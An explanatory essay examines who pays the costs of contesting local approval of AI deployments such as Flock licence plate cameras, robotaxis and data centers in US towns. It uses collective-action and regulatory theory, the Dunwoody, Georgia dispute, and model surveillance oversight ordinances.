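# Who Pays to Contest AI Deployments When Approval Is Local

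## How local approval works and what it costs to object

In the United States, towns and cities decide whether to allow many of the AI systems that people encounter in public. They make this decision for most licence plate readers and gunshot detectors, and in some states they may also make it for robotaxis (self-driving taxis). A local approval regime is an arrangement in which each city, county or town decides whether, or on what terms, a technology may operate there. Residents who dislike the outcome can contest it, which means trying to stop, change or reverse a deployment through hearings, records requests, campaigns, votes, complaints or lawsuits. All of these take time or money, and most of the evidence on who provides it is American.

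Dunwoody, Georgia, a suburb of Atlanta, had such a dispute in early 2026. On 13 April its city council met to vote on contracts with Flock Safety, an Atlanta company whose roadside cameras use AI to record each car's licence plate, make and other features, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). Jason Hunyar, a resident who sells software and had never been to a council meeting before that year, spoke against them, with a limit of three minutes. The previous month's agenda, which a council member posted in *Dunwoody Stratgic Planning Retreat* (2026), allows three minutes per speaker and thirty minutes for each public comment period. Dunwoody holds two of these periods at each meeting, so about twenty people can use their full time.

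Flock's staff did not have to queue for those minutes. A company representative gave the council a presentation in February, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Are we being watched?* (2026). On the night of the vote, Flock's chief legal officer attended online as a panellist, and when a council member asked for the company's position on the new terms, he said it was ready to sign, according to van Pelt's *Transcript for Dunwoody, GA, Council Meeting (2026-04-13)* (2026). The council approved the contracts unanimously, although thirteen of the fifteen people who commented that evening opposed Flock, by the count in the Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Dunwoody approves Flock contract after delays over security and privacy concerns* (2026).

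The objectors won some concessions. Hunyar's records requests had shown that Flock sales employees opened live cameras in the pool and gymnastics room of a Jewish community centre to demonstrate the product to another police agency. Flock replied that the city had authorised the demonstrations. The new agreement ends them and bars Flock from training its computer models on Dunwoody's data. Mayor Lynn Deutsch said after the meeting that ending the relationship had never been under consideration. Deutsch credits the cameras with reducing crime, and on the day of the vote the county police said that Flock had helped them find a suspect in two killings, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported.

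### Who decides what

Dunwoody could say yes or no because it was the customer. A city may have much less say over other technologies, such as robotaxis. The federal government regulates the cars through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for new vehicles, investigates defects and oversees recalls. Manufacturers certify their own compliance, and Congress has never passed a law specific to automated driving apart from some minor funding provisions, as Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out. States license human drivers, register vehicles and write traffic law, under the division of responsibilities that NHTSA set out for state legislatures in 2017. That leaves cities to manage streets and kerbs, control land use through zoning, and choose what to buy.

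No federal agency has a role comparable to NHTSA's for licence plate readers. The Intercept (2026) reported that several members of Congress have proposed bans or stricter rules. For now, though, states, councils and police departments make most of the decisions.

Cities get their powers from the state, which can take them back. Preemption is when a higher government removes a lower one's power to make rules on a subject. NACTO, an association of city transport officials, gives Florida and Texas as examples in its guide *Robotaxis Aren't Coming, They're Here*. Both states prohibit cities from regulating any part of robotaxi testing or service. California runs the permit process itself. Washington and Illinois are still working on frameworks, which NACTO expects to leave cities some authority. Congress could in turn preempt the states. The SELF DRIVE Act would override state and local bans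 on autonomous passenger vehicles, and a House panel advanced it 12 to 11 in February 2026, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). By summer, the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* called passage unlikely in the current session.

A higher-level rule can also leave part of the choice to towns. A floor is a minimum standard that towns may exceed, and a ceiling is a standard they may not exceed. Suppose a state requires police to delete license plate records after 30 days. That rule is a floor if towns may require deletion sooner, such as after ten days, and a ceiling if they may not.

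Who has to seek a decision also depends on what happens when nobody acts. Under local opt-in, which New York State considered for robotaxis in 2026, the technology may not operate until the locality approves it, so the firm has to seek approval. In a launch-first situation, the firm starts operating, whether or not it is allowed to, and objectors must then get it stopped. For example, a robotaxi company can start carrying passengers in a Texas city because it doesn't need the city's permission.

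The two sides usually differ in how much they have at stake and how organised they are. A diffuse group is many people who each gain or lose a little from a decision and are not organised to act on it, such as everyone who drives past a plate reader on the way to work. A concentrated interest is a firm or small group with enough at stake to pay for influencing the decision, as Flock has when a contract comes up for renewal. Flock is also a repeat player, meaning it fights the same kind of dispute many times and can reuse its staff, arguments and contacts. Jonathan Paz, interviewed in 404 Media's *Why a Flock Worker Quit*, used to represent the company at public hearings as a government affairs manager, while Hunyar was doing this kind of work for the first time.

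### Four different decisions

"Local approval" covers four kinds of decision, and an objector's chances depend partly on which one it is.

When a city buys an AI system, the council controls the money and the contract runs out, which gives objectors a date to work towards. On 9 November 2026, the council of Columbia, Missouri, voted 5 to 2 against renewing its contract with Flock after dozens of residents had urged it to drop the company (Matos, 2026, *Columbia City Council votes not to renew contract with Flock Safety*). Dunwoody's council must fund its agreement again each fiscal year, so the question can return there too. But a purchase can go through with little debate, or through an unelected official body.

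**Permits for private operators**

A robotaxi or scooter company sells rides to the public and needs no money from the city, only the use of its streets. If state law allows, the city can attach conditions, charge fees and revoke the permit. Otherwise, it can only try persuasion.

The developer of a data center, a building full of computers that run AI and other services, may ask a county for a zoning change that reclassifies farmland for industrial use. The request usually leads to a notice to neighbours and a public hearing. It concerns one site, and the people who mind most tend to live near it and each other, unlike drivers on a main road.

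A general ban settles many future purchases at once, but objectors have to get it onto the agenda themselves. One example in *AI Localism in Practice* (Marcucci, Kalkar and Verhulst) is San Francisco's ban on facial recognition by its police and other city departments. It covers only the city's own departments. *Building AI Governance in Municipalities from the Ground Up* (Sieber, Brandusescu and van Geuns, 2026) describes a similar limit in Canada, where municipalities govern AI in their own services but have no regulatory authority over how private firms develop it.

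### The costs and who can end up with them

Most of the costs below start with whoever decides to object. Few have to stay there.

| Cost | Who usually bears it | Who else could bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning that a deployment is planned | Residents who follow agendas | The city or the firm, by sending direct notice |
| Obtaining records | The person who asks, in fees and time | The city, by publishing the records or waiving fees |
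| Understanding the technology | Volunteers with relevant jobs | The city or the firm, by paying an independent reviewer |
| Attending | Residents, in evenings, lost wages and childcare | The city, through remote testimony or payment |
| Organising | A few volunteers | An established group and its donors |
| Suing | The plaintiff, and the city if it is the defendant | A legal charity, or the losing side where a law shifts legal fees |
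| Monitoring after the vote | Volunteers and journalists | A city auditor, or the firm if the contract says so |
| Running the process | Local taxpayers | The firm, through application fees |
| Lobbying, presenting and waiting for a decision | The firm | Its customers, through prices |
| Going without the technology | People it would have helped | Nobody, though a faster decision makes the wait shorter |

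Residents have to learn about a deployment before they can object to it, and that can be difficult. Dunwoody had been a Flock customer for years when Hunyar found out in December 2025, from a YouTube video about a security flaw in the cameras, according to the Atlanta Community Press Collective's *‘Communities are watching’* (2026). The city had always published its agendas, as the mayor pointed out, so residents could have found out by reading them. Milwaukee residents had less to look at, because waivers and sole-source contracts, which involve no competing bids, allowed the camera network to grow without the council's approval, as the Wisconsin Examiner's *Flock Safety spent $102,000 lobbying last year. Today cities are demanding safeguards* reported. In the same week as Dunwoody's vote, the board of Atlanta's economic development authority approved $536,000 for 33 new cameras. A member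 of two committees that advise on the funding told the Atlanta Community Press Collective that the public gets involved when the press release comes out.

Hunyar estimated that he had filed about 60 records requests before the vote. The city told him that reviewing one year of audit logs, which show who searched the system and why, would cost $5.4 million. That was more than he could afford, but the expense may also help explain why cities resist such requests. If the law required the city to do the same review for free, taxpayers would pay for it.

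Objectors then need someone who can interpret the documents they receive. One Dunwoody speaker worked in IT audit and had gone through Flock's published security reports, and another investigated fraud for a living. They provided for free expertise that a consultant would have charged for, and a town without such residents would have to manage without it. Even official reviewers can be short of time. The Police Accountability Board in Berkeley, California, received Flock's master contract on the afternoon of 10 March 2026 and noted that it gave the contract only a brief review for its recommendations that month (Berkeley Police Accountability Board, 2026).

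Attending takes more time than the three minutes allowed for speaking. Hunyar went to six meetings over several months. The council put off its vote twice, which gave the opposition time to grow but also meant another evening for everyone who wanted to be there. In East Palo Alto, California, residents came to a meeting in April 2026, but the council dropped a planned discussion of limits on police use of plate readers, the Mountain View Voice (2026) reported. Speakers can also run out of time. 404 Media's *What Happened When Flock Came to My Town* describes a journalist who addressed the council of Irmo, South Carolina, and did not get through the three pages they had written. San Diego allows one minute per item, according to the transcript in Red Tape Recordings' *City Council Meetings* (2026).

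Objectors are harder for a council to ignore when they organise. Hunyar was at first the only person raising Flock in public comment, but was eventually one of several dozen. Much of the organising can be done by a proxy group, an existing organisation such as a union, civil liberties group or disability association that speaks for people who are not organised. The ACLU of Georgia, a civil liberties group, has urged Atlanta's council to drop Flock and pass a surveillance oversight ordinance, a local law requiring public reports and a council vote before the city buys or uses surveillance technology. Some official proceedings also offer intervenor compensation, which pays public-interest participants for the cost of taking part.

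Lawsuits are usually the most expensive step. A private right of action lets affected residents sue to enforce a law themselves, but in the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers unless a statute sets a different rule. The city also pays when it defends the decision, and a firm that has lost a vote may sue as readily as a resident.

The work of objecting continues after the vote. The morning after Dunwoody's decision, Hunyar filed new requests, this time for the council members' communications with Flock. Removing a system can also take work. Verona's city government put bags over its cameras after Flock objected to their removal, according to 404 Media's *Flock ‘Objects to Our Removing Their Equipment’*. Larger organisations can monitor many more searches. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gave Senator Ron Wyden's office data from a records request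 that covered 11.4 million searches of Flock's network over six months. In more than 14% of them, the officer gave only the word "investigation" as the reason, with no case number.

Cities and firms also incur expenses. Dunwoody used outside counsel, as Rough Draft Atlanta (2026) reported, and spent two months negotiating a new master agreement after an argument that began over a $15,000-a-year software contract. NACTO advises cities to study state law and appoint a point person for robotaxis before the cars arrive, and some of that staff work falls even on cities that are not allowed to regulate them. Flock has spent more than $2 million lobbying Congress and state governments since January 2025, according to figures The Intercept took from the transparency group OpenSecrets. That total does not include the expense of local presentations, tailored contracts and postponed votes.

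The people who would have benefited from a technology are the easiest to overlook, because most of them never learn that a decision concerned them. Supporters of the SELF DRIVE Act argue that automated cars will save lives by reducing human error, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). If they are right, a long dispute over a permit means more people are hurt in crashes, and those people will not connect their injuries with a council meeting. The victim of a crime that a camera might have helped to solve is in a similar position. How much weight these lost benefits deserve depends on how well the particular system works. Safety advocates also see potential in automated cars but generally want more testing and stricter evaluation first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated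 Passenger Vehicles* (2025).

### The question in dispute

The central question is who bears these costs, and whether deciding town by town favours firms that can campaign everywhere over affected people who are scattered and unfunded. Critics of piecemeal approval say it does, because a firm can reuse its staff and arguments in each town while residents have to start afresh. Defenders of local approval answer that a town council is the one place where people without money can realistically stop a deployment. Others distrust the local veto because they think it mostly serves incumbents who are already organised, and that state or national rules would serve the wider public better.

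## The case that piecemeal approval favours well-resourced firms

Anyone who argues that town-by-town approval favours firms has to explain why residents would lose, since they elect the council and far outnumber the staff of any firm that wants to operate there. Most of the argument rests on an explanation from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson held that a large group whose members would all gain by acting together will usually fail to act, even if they agree on the goal and how to reach it. The goal is a collective good, which every member enjoys once anyone has provided it, so each member does best by letting the others provide it.

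### A campaign that everyone wants and nobody funds

Suppose a firm wants to install an AI system in a town of 60,000 people. The system would cost each resident $10 in lost privacy, taxes or inconvenience, for a total of $600,000, while the firm would gain only $400,000. Residents could stop the system with a $60,000 campaign, so if everyone paid an equal share, each would spend $1 to save $10.

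Yet no resident has a reason to pay first. A resident who funded the whole campaign would spend $60,000 to save $10. Giving even $1 makes financial sense only if it raises the chance of winning by at least ten percentage points, and one dollar out of 60,000 won't do that. If the neighbours raise the money anyway, a resident who gave nothing gets the same protection. About 6,000 people would each have to give the full $10 before the contributors broke even, and somebody would have to find them. The firm, by contrast, keeps the whole $400,000, so it has a reason to spend up to that amount on winning. Olson called a large firm with a political interest of its own a "group of one".

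Olson gave three reasons why larger groups are worse at furthering their shared interests. As a group grows, each member's share of the benefit shrinks, it becomes less likely that a few members will gain enough to pay for everyone, and the cost of organising rises. A group also needs some minimum of organisation before it can achieve anything, so the first step is expensive. He rejected a solution similar to asking residents to pledge money on condition that the others do too. Unless the plan needs every member's pledge, each can still leave it to the others, and if it needs them all, any member can hold out for a bribe.

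In Olson's account, large groups organise when they can offer members something that non-members don't get. The American Farm Bureau grew this way. The government's agricultural adviser in each county helped farmers who joined first, and helped the others last or not at all. Opponents of a camera contract have little of this kind to offer, since a neighbour who stays at home lives with the same result. They may do better by going to an existing union or association, because its members have already organised for some other purpose.

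This theory does not easily explain why Jason Hunyar began Dunwoody's campaign almost alone, since his own share of any benefit was presumably small. Olson accepted that altruistic or irrational people might act for their group, but thought that this usually made no practical difference. In a town of 60,000, however, one such person may be enough to start a dispute, though it is less clear whether one is enough to win it.

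### How widely the losses fall

Suppose the same $600,000 falls on 100 households, at $6,000 each. Splitting the $60,000 campaign evenly would cost each household $600, and even if only eleven pay, those eleven come out ahead. No household would pay the whole $60,000 alone, but each can see who has contributed and can threaten to stop paying if too many neighbours don't contribute. Olson thought that a group of this size might or might not act. If one landowner stood to lose $100,000, they would have reason to fund the campaign alone, and the others would benefit without paying.

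The theory therefore predicts that people who live beside a proposed data center will organise more readily than people who drive past a camera, even if the two groups lose the same amount in total. The neighbours may still lose, because many households don't have the $600 that the example assumes each can spare. *AI backlash is brewing* (Institute for Human Rights and Business, 2026) reports that communities near data centers are often consulted but rarely feel heard. It recommends community benefit agreements, in which a developer makes enforceable promises on, for example, local jobs or environmental protection, but adds that these agreements depend on bargaining power, which some communities have much less of than others.

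The political scientist James Q. Wilson distinguished four kinds of politics by how widely gains and losses spread. DeLong (1982) sets them out in *Models of Regulation*, a review of Wilson's book *The Politics of Regulation*. The table applies Wilson's labels to local decisions about AI.

| | A few gain a lot | Many gain a little |
|---|---|---|
| **A few lose a lot** | Interest group politics: a robotaxi company against taxi drivers | Entrepreneurial politics: a ban on plate readers, which costs a few vendors their contracts |
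| **Many lose a little** | Client politics: a camera contract that mainly benefits the vendor | Majoritarian politics: a city phone line that uses AI and that taxpayers fund |

Critics of piecemeal approval mostly worry about client politics, where the winner has a strong reason to turn up and the losers have little. Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* lists spending on rivers and harbours as an example. A ban on plate readers has the opposite pattern, so it would need a "political entrepreneur" willing to rouse many people who each have little at stake.

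The two sides dispute the facts that determine whether a camera contract belongs under client politics. It does if the cameras do little except earn money for the vendor. If they prevent a good deal of crime, the benefits are as widespread as the costs, and the vendor's profit is only one of those benefits. As DeLong notes, the legal scholar Peter Schuck raised the general problem that often nobody knows in advance how the costs and benefits will fall. Wilson was also wary of capture theory, the broader claim that regulated firms simply control their regulators. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he began the project behind the book partly to test that theory, and found it much too simple. His work therefore supports the critics only on the claim that firms do well under certain distributions of gains and losses.

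### What a firm saves by campaigning in many towns

So far the example has involved one town. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter explained what changes when one side has the same dispute repeatedly. He compared repeat players, such as insurance companies, with "one-shotters" who rarely go to court, such as accident victims. He wrote about litigation but believed a similar analysis could apply to regulation and lawmaking.

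Repeat players can reuse their staff, arguments and contacts, and they can write the standard contract before any dispute begins. They can accept losing one case if they do well over the whole series. They can also pursue cases that may set a helpful precedent and settle those that may set a bad one. Galanter quotes a study of disputes between American carmakers and their dealers, in which a manufacturer could afford to put $40,000 of lawyers' time into a case it could have settled for $10,000, because the ruling would guide later cases. An AI company might likewise spend more on the first town in a region to vote than the contract there is worth.

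Suppose the firm in the invented example wants to enter 200 towns like the first. It spends $1 million once, on research, presentations and a standard contract, and then $20,000 in each town. That comes to $5 million, or $25,000 a town. Residents who start from scratch in each town spend $60,000 a town, or $12 million in total. The firm spends less per town than the residents only if it enters more than 25 towns. If it stopped at ten, it would average $120,000 a town, twice what the residents spend.

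Even at $60,000 a town, though, residents would spend a tenth of what they stand to lose, which would still be worthwhile if somebody could collect the money. In this example, the difficulty Olson described does more harm than the one Galanter described.

The comparison changes again if towns share materials. Suppose $40,000 of each campaign's spending pays for work that other towns could reuse, such as technical research, a draft ordinance and templates for records requests. If one group does this work once for all 200 towns, the residents' average cost falls to $20,200 per town, below the firm's $25,000. Sharing among only eight towns would be enough to match the firm. But the shared work is a collective good for 12 million people, and someone must fund it. The most likely funder is a proxy group whose donors already pay for staff. Each town would still have to raise its own $20,000.

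A national civil liberties group that supplies this material is a repeat player too. Galanter noted that repeat players are not always rich and that some act on behalf of people who aren't. Epp, in *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"*, summarises the prediction as saying that parties with more resources generally do better because they are more likely to be repeat players with the organisation to take advantage of it.

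Suppose, finally, that the firm can reapply after a refusal. If residents have a 0.7 chance of winning each round, they have only a 0.34 chance of winning three in a row, so the firm will probably get approval within three rounds even though it would probably lose any single vote. The firm has good reason to keep trying, since each attempt costs it $20,000 and has an expected gain of $120,000 (a 0.3 chance of $400,000). If the contest ends when the firm wins or after three rounds, residents would spend about $131,000 on average and the firm about $44,000.

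This result relies on two assumptions. The first is that a refusal doesn't change the odds in the next round, though it might encourage residents or exhaust them. The second is that an approval is permanent, which isn't true where funding comes up for a vote every year, as in Dunwoody. Reapplying favours whichever side's victories last longer.

### Why a council may side with the firm

The example also treats the council as a neutral judge, though it has interests of its own. It often has experience too. Galanter lists a developer's dispute with a suburban municipality as one between two repeat players. A city with a planning department and a lawyer could in principle do for its residents much of what they can't organise for themselves, but it may not want to. *A Classic at 25*, a later reflection on Galanter's article, argues that doing well in court has relatively little to do with why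 the "haves" do well in life. If the same is true of council hearings, much of a firm's advantage may come from what officials want before the hearing opens.

Paul Peterson's *City Limits* (1981) is the classic account of what cities want. He argued that cities, unlike nations, can't issue currency, control imports or keep outsiders from entering. As Schragger (2013) explains in *Is a Progressive City Possible?*, Peterson concluded that, because firms and wealthier residents can leave, a city that taxes them heavily risks losing the revenue that pays for its services. Cities therefore compete for investment, and Peterson thought that this also shapes how they make decisions. The Economic Development Curmudgeon, a columnist for people who recruit businesses to cities, quotes him on this in *Are Economic Developers Still Held Hostage to the Mobility of Capital?* According to Peterson, officials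 and business leaders tend to keep decisions about growth projects closed until the project is nearly complete, and a group that objects is unlikely to gain much support and can cause delay only by suing.

Salon's *“Local control” of data centers is a Big Tech con*, a commentary from August 2026, makes much the same argument about AI. Both candidates for governor of Wisconsin had endorsed local control of data centers. The commentary objects that this in practice means control by local governments, which it calls "structurally overmatched, underfunded" and open to pressure from technology companies. By its figures, direct federal aid fell from roughly 15–25% of municipal revenues in the late 1970s to 3% by the 2000s. Cities therefore compete for tax revenue, often by offering tax breaks that reduce it. The commentary doubts that banning non-disclosure agreements with developers would help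 much, because a town that needs the money would accept the same terms in public.

Its examples fit Peterson's description closely. In Memphis, the chamber of commerce and the mayor's office avoided the usual rezoning and hearings for a data center owned by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and residents learned of it from a press conference. In Fort Worth, Texas, the mayor and eight council members accepted $46,000 in campaign contributions from the head of a company whose data center they later helped to advance. That averages about $5,000 per official, which is small compared with the value of such a project, though the contributions don't prove that the money changed anyone's vote.

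Salon chose cases in which residents lost, so they don't show how often residents lose. One of them is also evidence against the argument. After residents protested, Fort Worth's council passed a 90-day moratorium on data centers. It came too late to affect the project already approved, and Salon calls it "laughably unambitious", but the council did reverse course, which it supposedly could not afford to do.

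Schragger accepts that investment is mobile but thinks the limits on cities are "more political than economic". Cities depend on local property taxes, for example, because of laws that states could change. Schragger puts business subsidies at more than $80 billion a year and says there is no evidence that they create or keep jobs. If that is right, many councils are giving in to a threat they overestimate. *Mobile Capital, Local Economic Regulation, and the Democratic City* also describes cities that have attached conditions to development money, excluded chain stores and set their own minimum wages. Businesses that have to be where their customers are can't easily leave when a city regulates them. The Curmudgeon replies that cities can regulate hamburger chains this way but not a company like Google, and that they subsidise data centers rather than regulate them.

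Many of the AI systems in this dispute resemble the hamburger chain. A robotaxi company can't carry passengers in Atlanta from a garage in another state, and a city that turns down a camera contract saves money. Peterson's argument applies much better to data centers, which developers can often build elsewhere and whose revenue the council may badly want. But Olson's argument is weakest for data centers, because the losses fall on identifiable neighbours who have strong reasons to organise. It fits cameras better, because the affected residents are scattered, but in those cases the council doesn't need the firm's investment. Both theories are useful to the critics, but they seldom both apply strongly to the same dispute.

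### Where the argument can fail

Much depends on what happens if nobody acts. Galanter observed that slow, overloaded institutions protect whoever already has the thing in dispute. When firms can launch first, that is the firm. Under local opt-in, delay hurts the firm, which must pay to make the first move. In the invented example, it would still spend its $20,000 on a town of 60,000. But if its gain is proportional to population, at about $6.67 a resident, a town of fewer than 3,000 isn't worth the expense, and residents there keep the system out without spending anything. A default of "no" gives larger towns less protection, because a willing council can approve the system at an ordinary meeting and objectors still have to organise in time.

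A refusal in one town can also inspire others. If five more towns refuse as a result, the firm loses $2.4 million instead of $400,000, and the cost of the first campaign works out at $10,000 per town helped. Operating in many places becomes a weakness for the firm, because other towns may ask for any concession it makes in one. Residents who will never deal with the firm again can fight without fear of reprisals, an advantage that Galanter recognised in some one-shotters. A firm that foresees this will spend much more on the first town, or withdraw its proposal before the vote so that there is no refusal to copy.

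The most serious difficulty for the critics is that they must compare local approval with an alternative. Suppose the state decides once for all 200 towns. Residents no longer need to run 200 campaigns, and their combined stake rises to $120 million. But the firm's stake also rises, from $400,000 to $80 million, and it can afford to lobby accordingly, as ride-hailing companies did in state capitals. Each resident still has only $10 to lose, and there are now 12 million people to organise.

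Olson can be read as supporting either side. He thought business was less formidable on questions that divide the whole nation, because it then faces organised labour and other large groups, but that single industries did very well in national politics, winning tariffs and tax loopholes at the expense of millions of consumers. A state law on robotaxis seems closer to a tariff than to a question that divides the nation. In an extract published in the University of Virginia School of Law's *Scholar's Corner*, Schragger warns that the effects of moving power between levels of government are not always predictable. The free-rider problem exists at every level, so the case against piecemeal approval in particular has to rest on the cost of starting again in each town and the competition between towns for investment.

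### What would count against it

American environmental law is a partial counterexample. People who breathe polluted air are a diffuse group and polluters are a concentrated interest, so by Olson's reasoning strict clean air laws should hardly exist. Melnick, in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (1998), explains how environmental groups overcame this disadvantage. Foundations paid some of their early costs. Some groups collected legal fees when they won cases and used the money for the next ones. Members sent small sums because they believed in the cause, and politicians feared that activists could turn an inattentive public against them. Melnick concludes that Olson's model was "not so much wrong as seriously incomplete". However, these groups had only one Congress to watch, and watching hundreds of councils would be harder.

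Wikisum, a site of student notes, quotes Wilson's own hypothesis that the more decentralised political power is, the more incentive people have to form voluntary associations. If that is true of AI, towns that vote on cameras or robotaxis should produce new local groups that outlast the first vote.

Other findings would count against the critics more directly. Scattered residents with little money might often win without help from an established group. Checking this would require counting every proposal in a state, including those that passed without anyone noticing, because news reports over-represent towns where people fought. A firm's hundredth town might prove no easier than its tenth, which would suggest that experience is worth less than Galanter's reasoning implies. Refusals might last, either because firms rarely return or because they lose again when they do. And towns short of revenue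 might reject data centers as often as wealthy ones, contrary to what Peterson would expect.

If firms tried hard to escape local approval, that would also count against the critics' view, since firms should have little reason to abolish an arrangement that favours them. Even a firm that wins nearly everywhere might support preemption to avoid paying for 200 campaigns, which cost $5 million in the invented example. But a firm that spent much more than that to move the decision from towns to the state would presumably be afraid of losing in the towns.

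## The case that local approval is the veto residents can most easily use

Tobacco companies tried to move decisions out of the towns. "We could never win at the local level," said Victor Crawford, a former lobbyist for the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association. He said that its first priority was therefore preemption, by Congress if possible and by the states if not. The remark appears in Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights' *The Tobacco Industry on Why it Needs Preemption* (2017), a set of quotations chosen by a group that campaigns for smokefree laws. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Better tobacco control policy starts locally* (2022) similarly reports that the industry had more success persuading state legislators to override strong local rules with weak state ones than fighting city by city.

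Defenders of local approval think AI firms have the same weakness. They include the civil liberties groups behind surveillance oversight ordinances, associations of city officials, and commentators who see a vote on a data center as one of the few ways citizens can influence AI companies. Others write about "AI localism", a term Stefaan Verhulst and Mona Sloane coined in 2020 for local decision-makers' efforts to govern AI in their own communities. Their essay, reprinted in The Financial Express as *Realising 'AI localism' potential*, argues that national AI strategies are mostly plans for competing with other countries, which has left cities to work out the rules. Not all of these people want towns to have a veto, and some of their arguments support a veto better than others.

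### Reaching a council

One argument is that a small group of residents can influence a town council more easily than a state legislature. Suppose the invented town of 60,000 has a council of seven, and its state of 12 million people has a lower house of 120. There are about 8,600 residents for each council member and 100,000 for each member of the lower house. Objectors need four votes to ban a technology in the town, but a statewide ban takes 61 votes in the lower house, a majority in the other chamber and the governor's signature. Thirty people, or one in every 2,000 residents, can fill a small council chamber. The same proportion of the state would be 6,000 people, most of whom would have to travel to the capital.

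Campaigns to pause data center construction seem to fit this pattern. By April 2026, legislators had proposed statewide moratoriums in at least twelve states, according to Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026). Only Maine's legislature passed one, and the governor vetoed it. Dozens of cities, towns and counties had already enacted their own. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the United States has only fifty states but tens of thousands of local governments, so dozens of local moratoriums are a tiny share of the possible total. However, most localities have probably never had a large data center to vote on.

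### Why one victory isn't enough for the firm

Separate decisions also make it harder for a firm to win approval in every town. Suppose the firm has a 90% chance of approval wherever it asks. If the state decides for all 200 towns, the chance that every town gets the system is also 90%. If the towns decide independently, the chance that all 200 approve is less than one in a billion.

The firm expects to win 180 towns on average under either arrangement, but with local approval, about 20 towns will almost certainly refuse, whatever state officials think. For a camera vendor, 180 contracts may be enough, and drivers from the other 20 towns will still pass its cameras when they leave town. Local refusals therefore matter most if other places copy them.

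This did happen with tobacco. By the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's count, 540 localities raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 before the federal government did. *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* notes that states have often adopted tobacco rules after a critical mass of their communities had done so. But tobacco's harms were well established, and its opponents had the support of doctors, an unusually respected proxy group. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Fighting preemption laws for tobacco regulation*, for example, gives the academy's members a ready-made argument that the industry can focus its lobbying better on state legislatures. Few opponents of plate readers have anything similar.

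Verhulst and Sloane describe cities as "laboratories" that can try different rules and learn from each other. Surveillance ordinances already vary in ways that would allow this. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) compared the first 18 to advise people drafting later ones. In Oakland, California, volunteers with an interest in privacy review proposals before the council votes. San Francisco gives the job to a committee of fifteen, including thirteen heads of city departments. EFF sees a case for each model, since officials may have more time to review proposals but may hesitate to refuse a colleague's request.

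Copying works less well when nobody records the results, because a city can adopt a popular rule without knowing whether it did any good elsewhere. *AI Localism in Action* (2025), from the GovLab, the New York University research centre that Verhulst co-founded, reports that cities rarely monitor or share their initiatives, which forces others to start from scratch. An earlier GovLab essay in The Conversation, *How to stop our cities from being turned into AI jungles* (2022), said there was no systematic method for assessing whether local measures work or are even needed.

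### What cities notice first

City staff sometimes see problems that distant regulators don't count. San Francisco documented more than 600 incidents involving self-driving vehicles between June 2022 and June 2023, according to NACTO's *Principles for Autonomous Vehicles on City Streets* (2024). In August 2023 the city's fire chief testified that driverless cars had interfered with emergencies at least 55 times that year, such as by running over hoses or blocking station driveways. When NACTO published its principles, federal rules required companies to report crashes, but not cases where a stopped car blocked an ambulance without hitting anything. Residents took such problems to city leaders, who often had no legal power to respond.

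The 600 incidents don't show how risky the cars were, because companies didn't have to report how many vehicles they ran or how far they drove. NACTO wants federal safety standards, reports of every incident to all three levels of government, and local power to enforce traffic law and set conditions on the service, but it doesn't conclude that cities should be able to keep robotaxis out. A regulator that listened to city staff could act on what they observe without giving the city a veto.

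Where the state has taken away most of a city's powers, NACTO suggests that the city use the ones it still has. Robotaxi companies need land to charge their cars, so a city could ask for data on the service when it considers approving a depot. The city can also count complaints to 311, the phone line for non-emergency requests.

Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025), who write about AI localism, argue more broadly in *The case for local and regional public engagement in governing artificial intelligence* that residents understand how a system would affect their community and are more likely to trust decisions they can watch and influence. They contrast local engagement with a global citizens' assembly on climate change, whose declaration consisted of seven one-sentence statements and had little visible effect on policy.

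But local people don't always agree with each other. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a study in which Montreal residents rated pictures of streets. They agreed more about some visible features than about whether a street was inclusive, and group discussion reduced their disagreement but didn't end it. Mushkani argues that cities should record such disagreements instead of averaging them away. A council that listens only to the thirty people in its chamber may not learn about these disagreements.

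### Making the other side ask first

Supporters of local opt-in want whoever proposes a system to justify it before it starts. Once it is running, the evidence of harm is often in records that only the city or the firm holds. EFF complains that police often adopt surveillance technology in secret, "after hearing from no one except corporate sales agents". Outside funding can make secret adoption easier. According to the ACLU of Massachusetts' *Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS)*, police departments have spent hundreds of millions of dollars in federal anti-terrorism grants on surveillance equipment since 2001, usually without any public debate.

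The ACLU's *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* (2024) is a model ordinance that would require a city agency to get the council's approval before it buys surveillance technology or applies for a grant to pay for it. The agency must first publish a report on the system's cost and possible harms, and a policy that lists the permitted uses and how long the data will be kept. Both must be online for at least 21 days before a public hearing, where residents can testify in person, online or in writing. The council may approve the request only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal protects civil rights, and that no group will suffer a disparate impact.

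Technology already in use has to go through the same process. The agency has 120 days from when the law takes effect to begin seeking approval. If the council hasn't approved the system within 180 days of the submission, even because it never voted, the agency must stop using it. Under such a law, residents of a town like Dunwoody would have a date to prepare for and would get a description of the system without having to request it.

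The ACLU supports local approval on principle as well as for practical reasons. ACLU of Virginia's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance* (2017) argues that communities and their elected officials should decide on surveillance, not the police alone, because it bears most heavily on communities of colour, poor neighbourhoods and politically active groups. The idea also appeals to people who worry more about federal power. The campaign's 17 national partners at its launch included the NAACP and the Tenth Amendment Center, which wants to limit the federal government, according to the ACLU's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance Effort Launches with First Wave of Legislation*.

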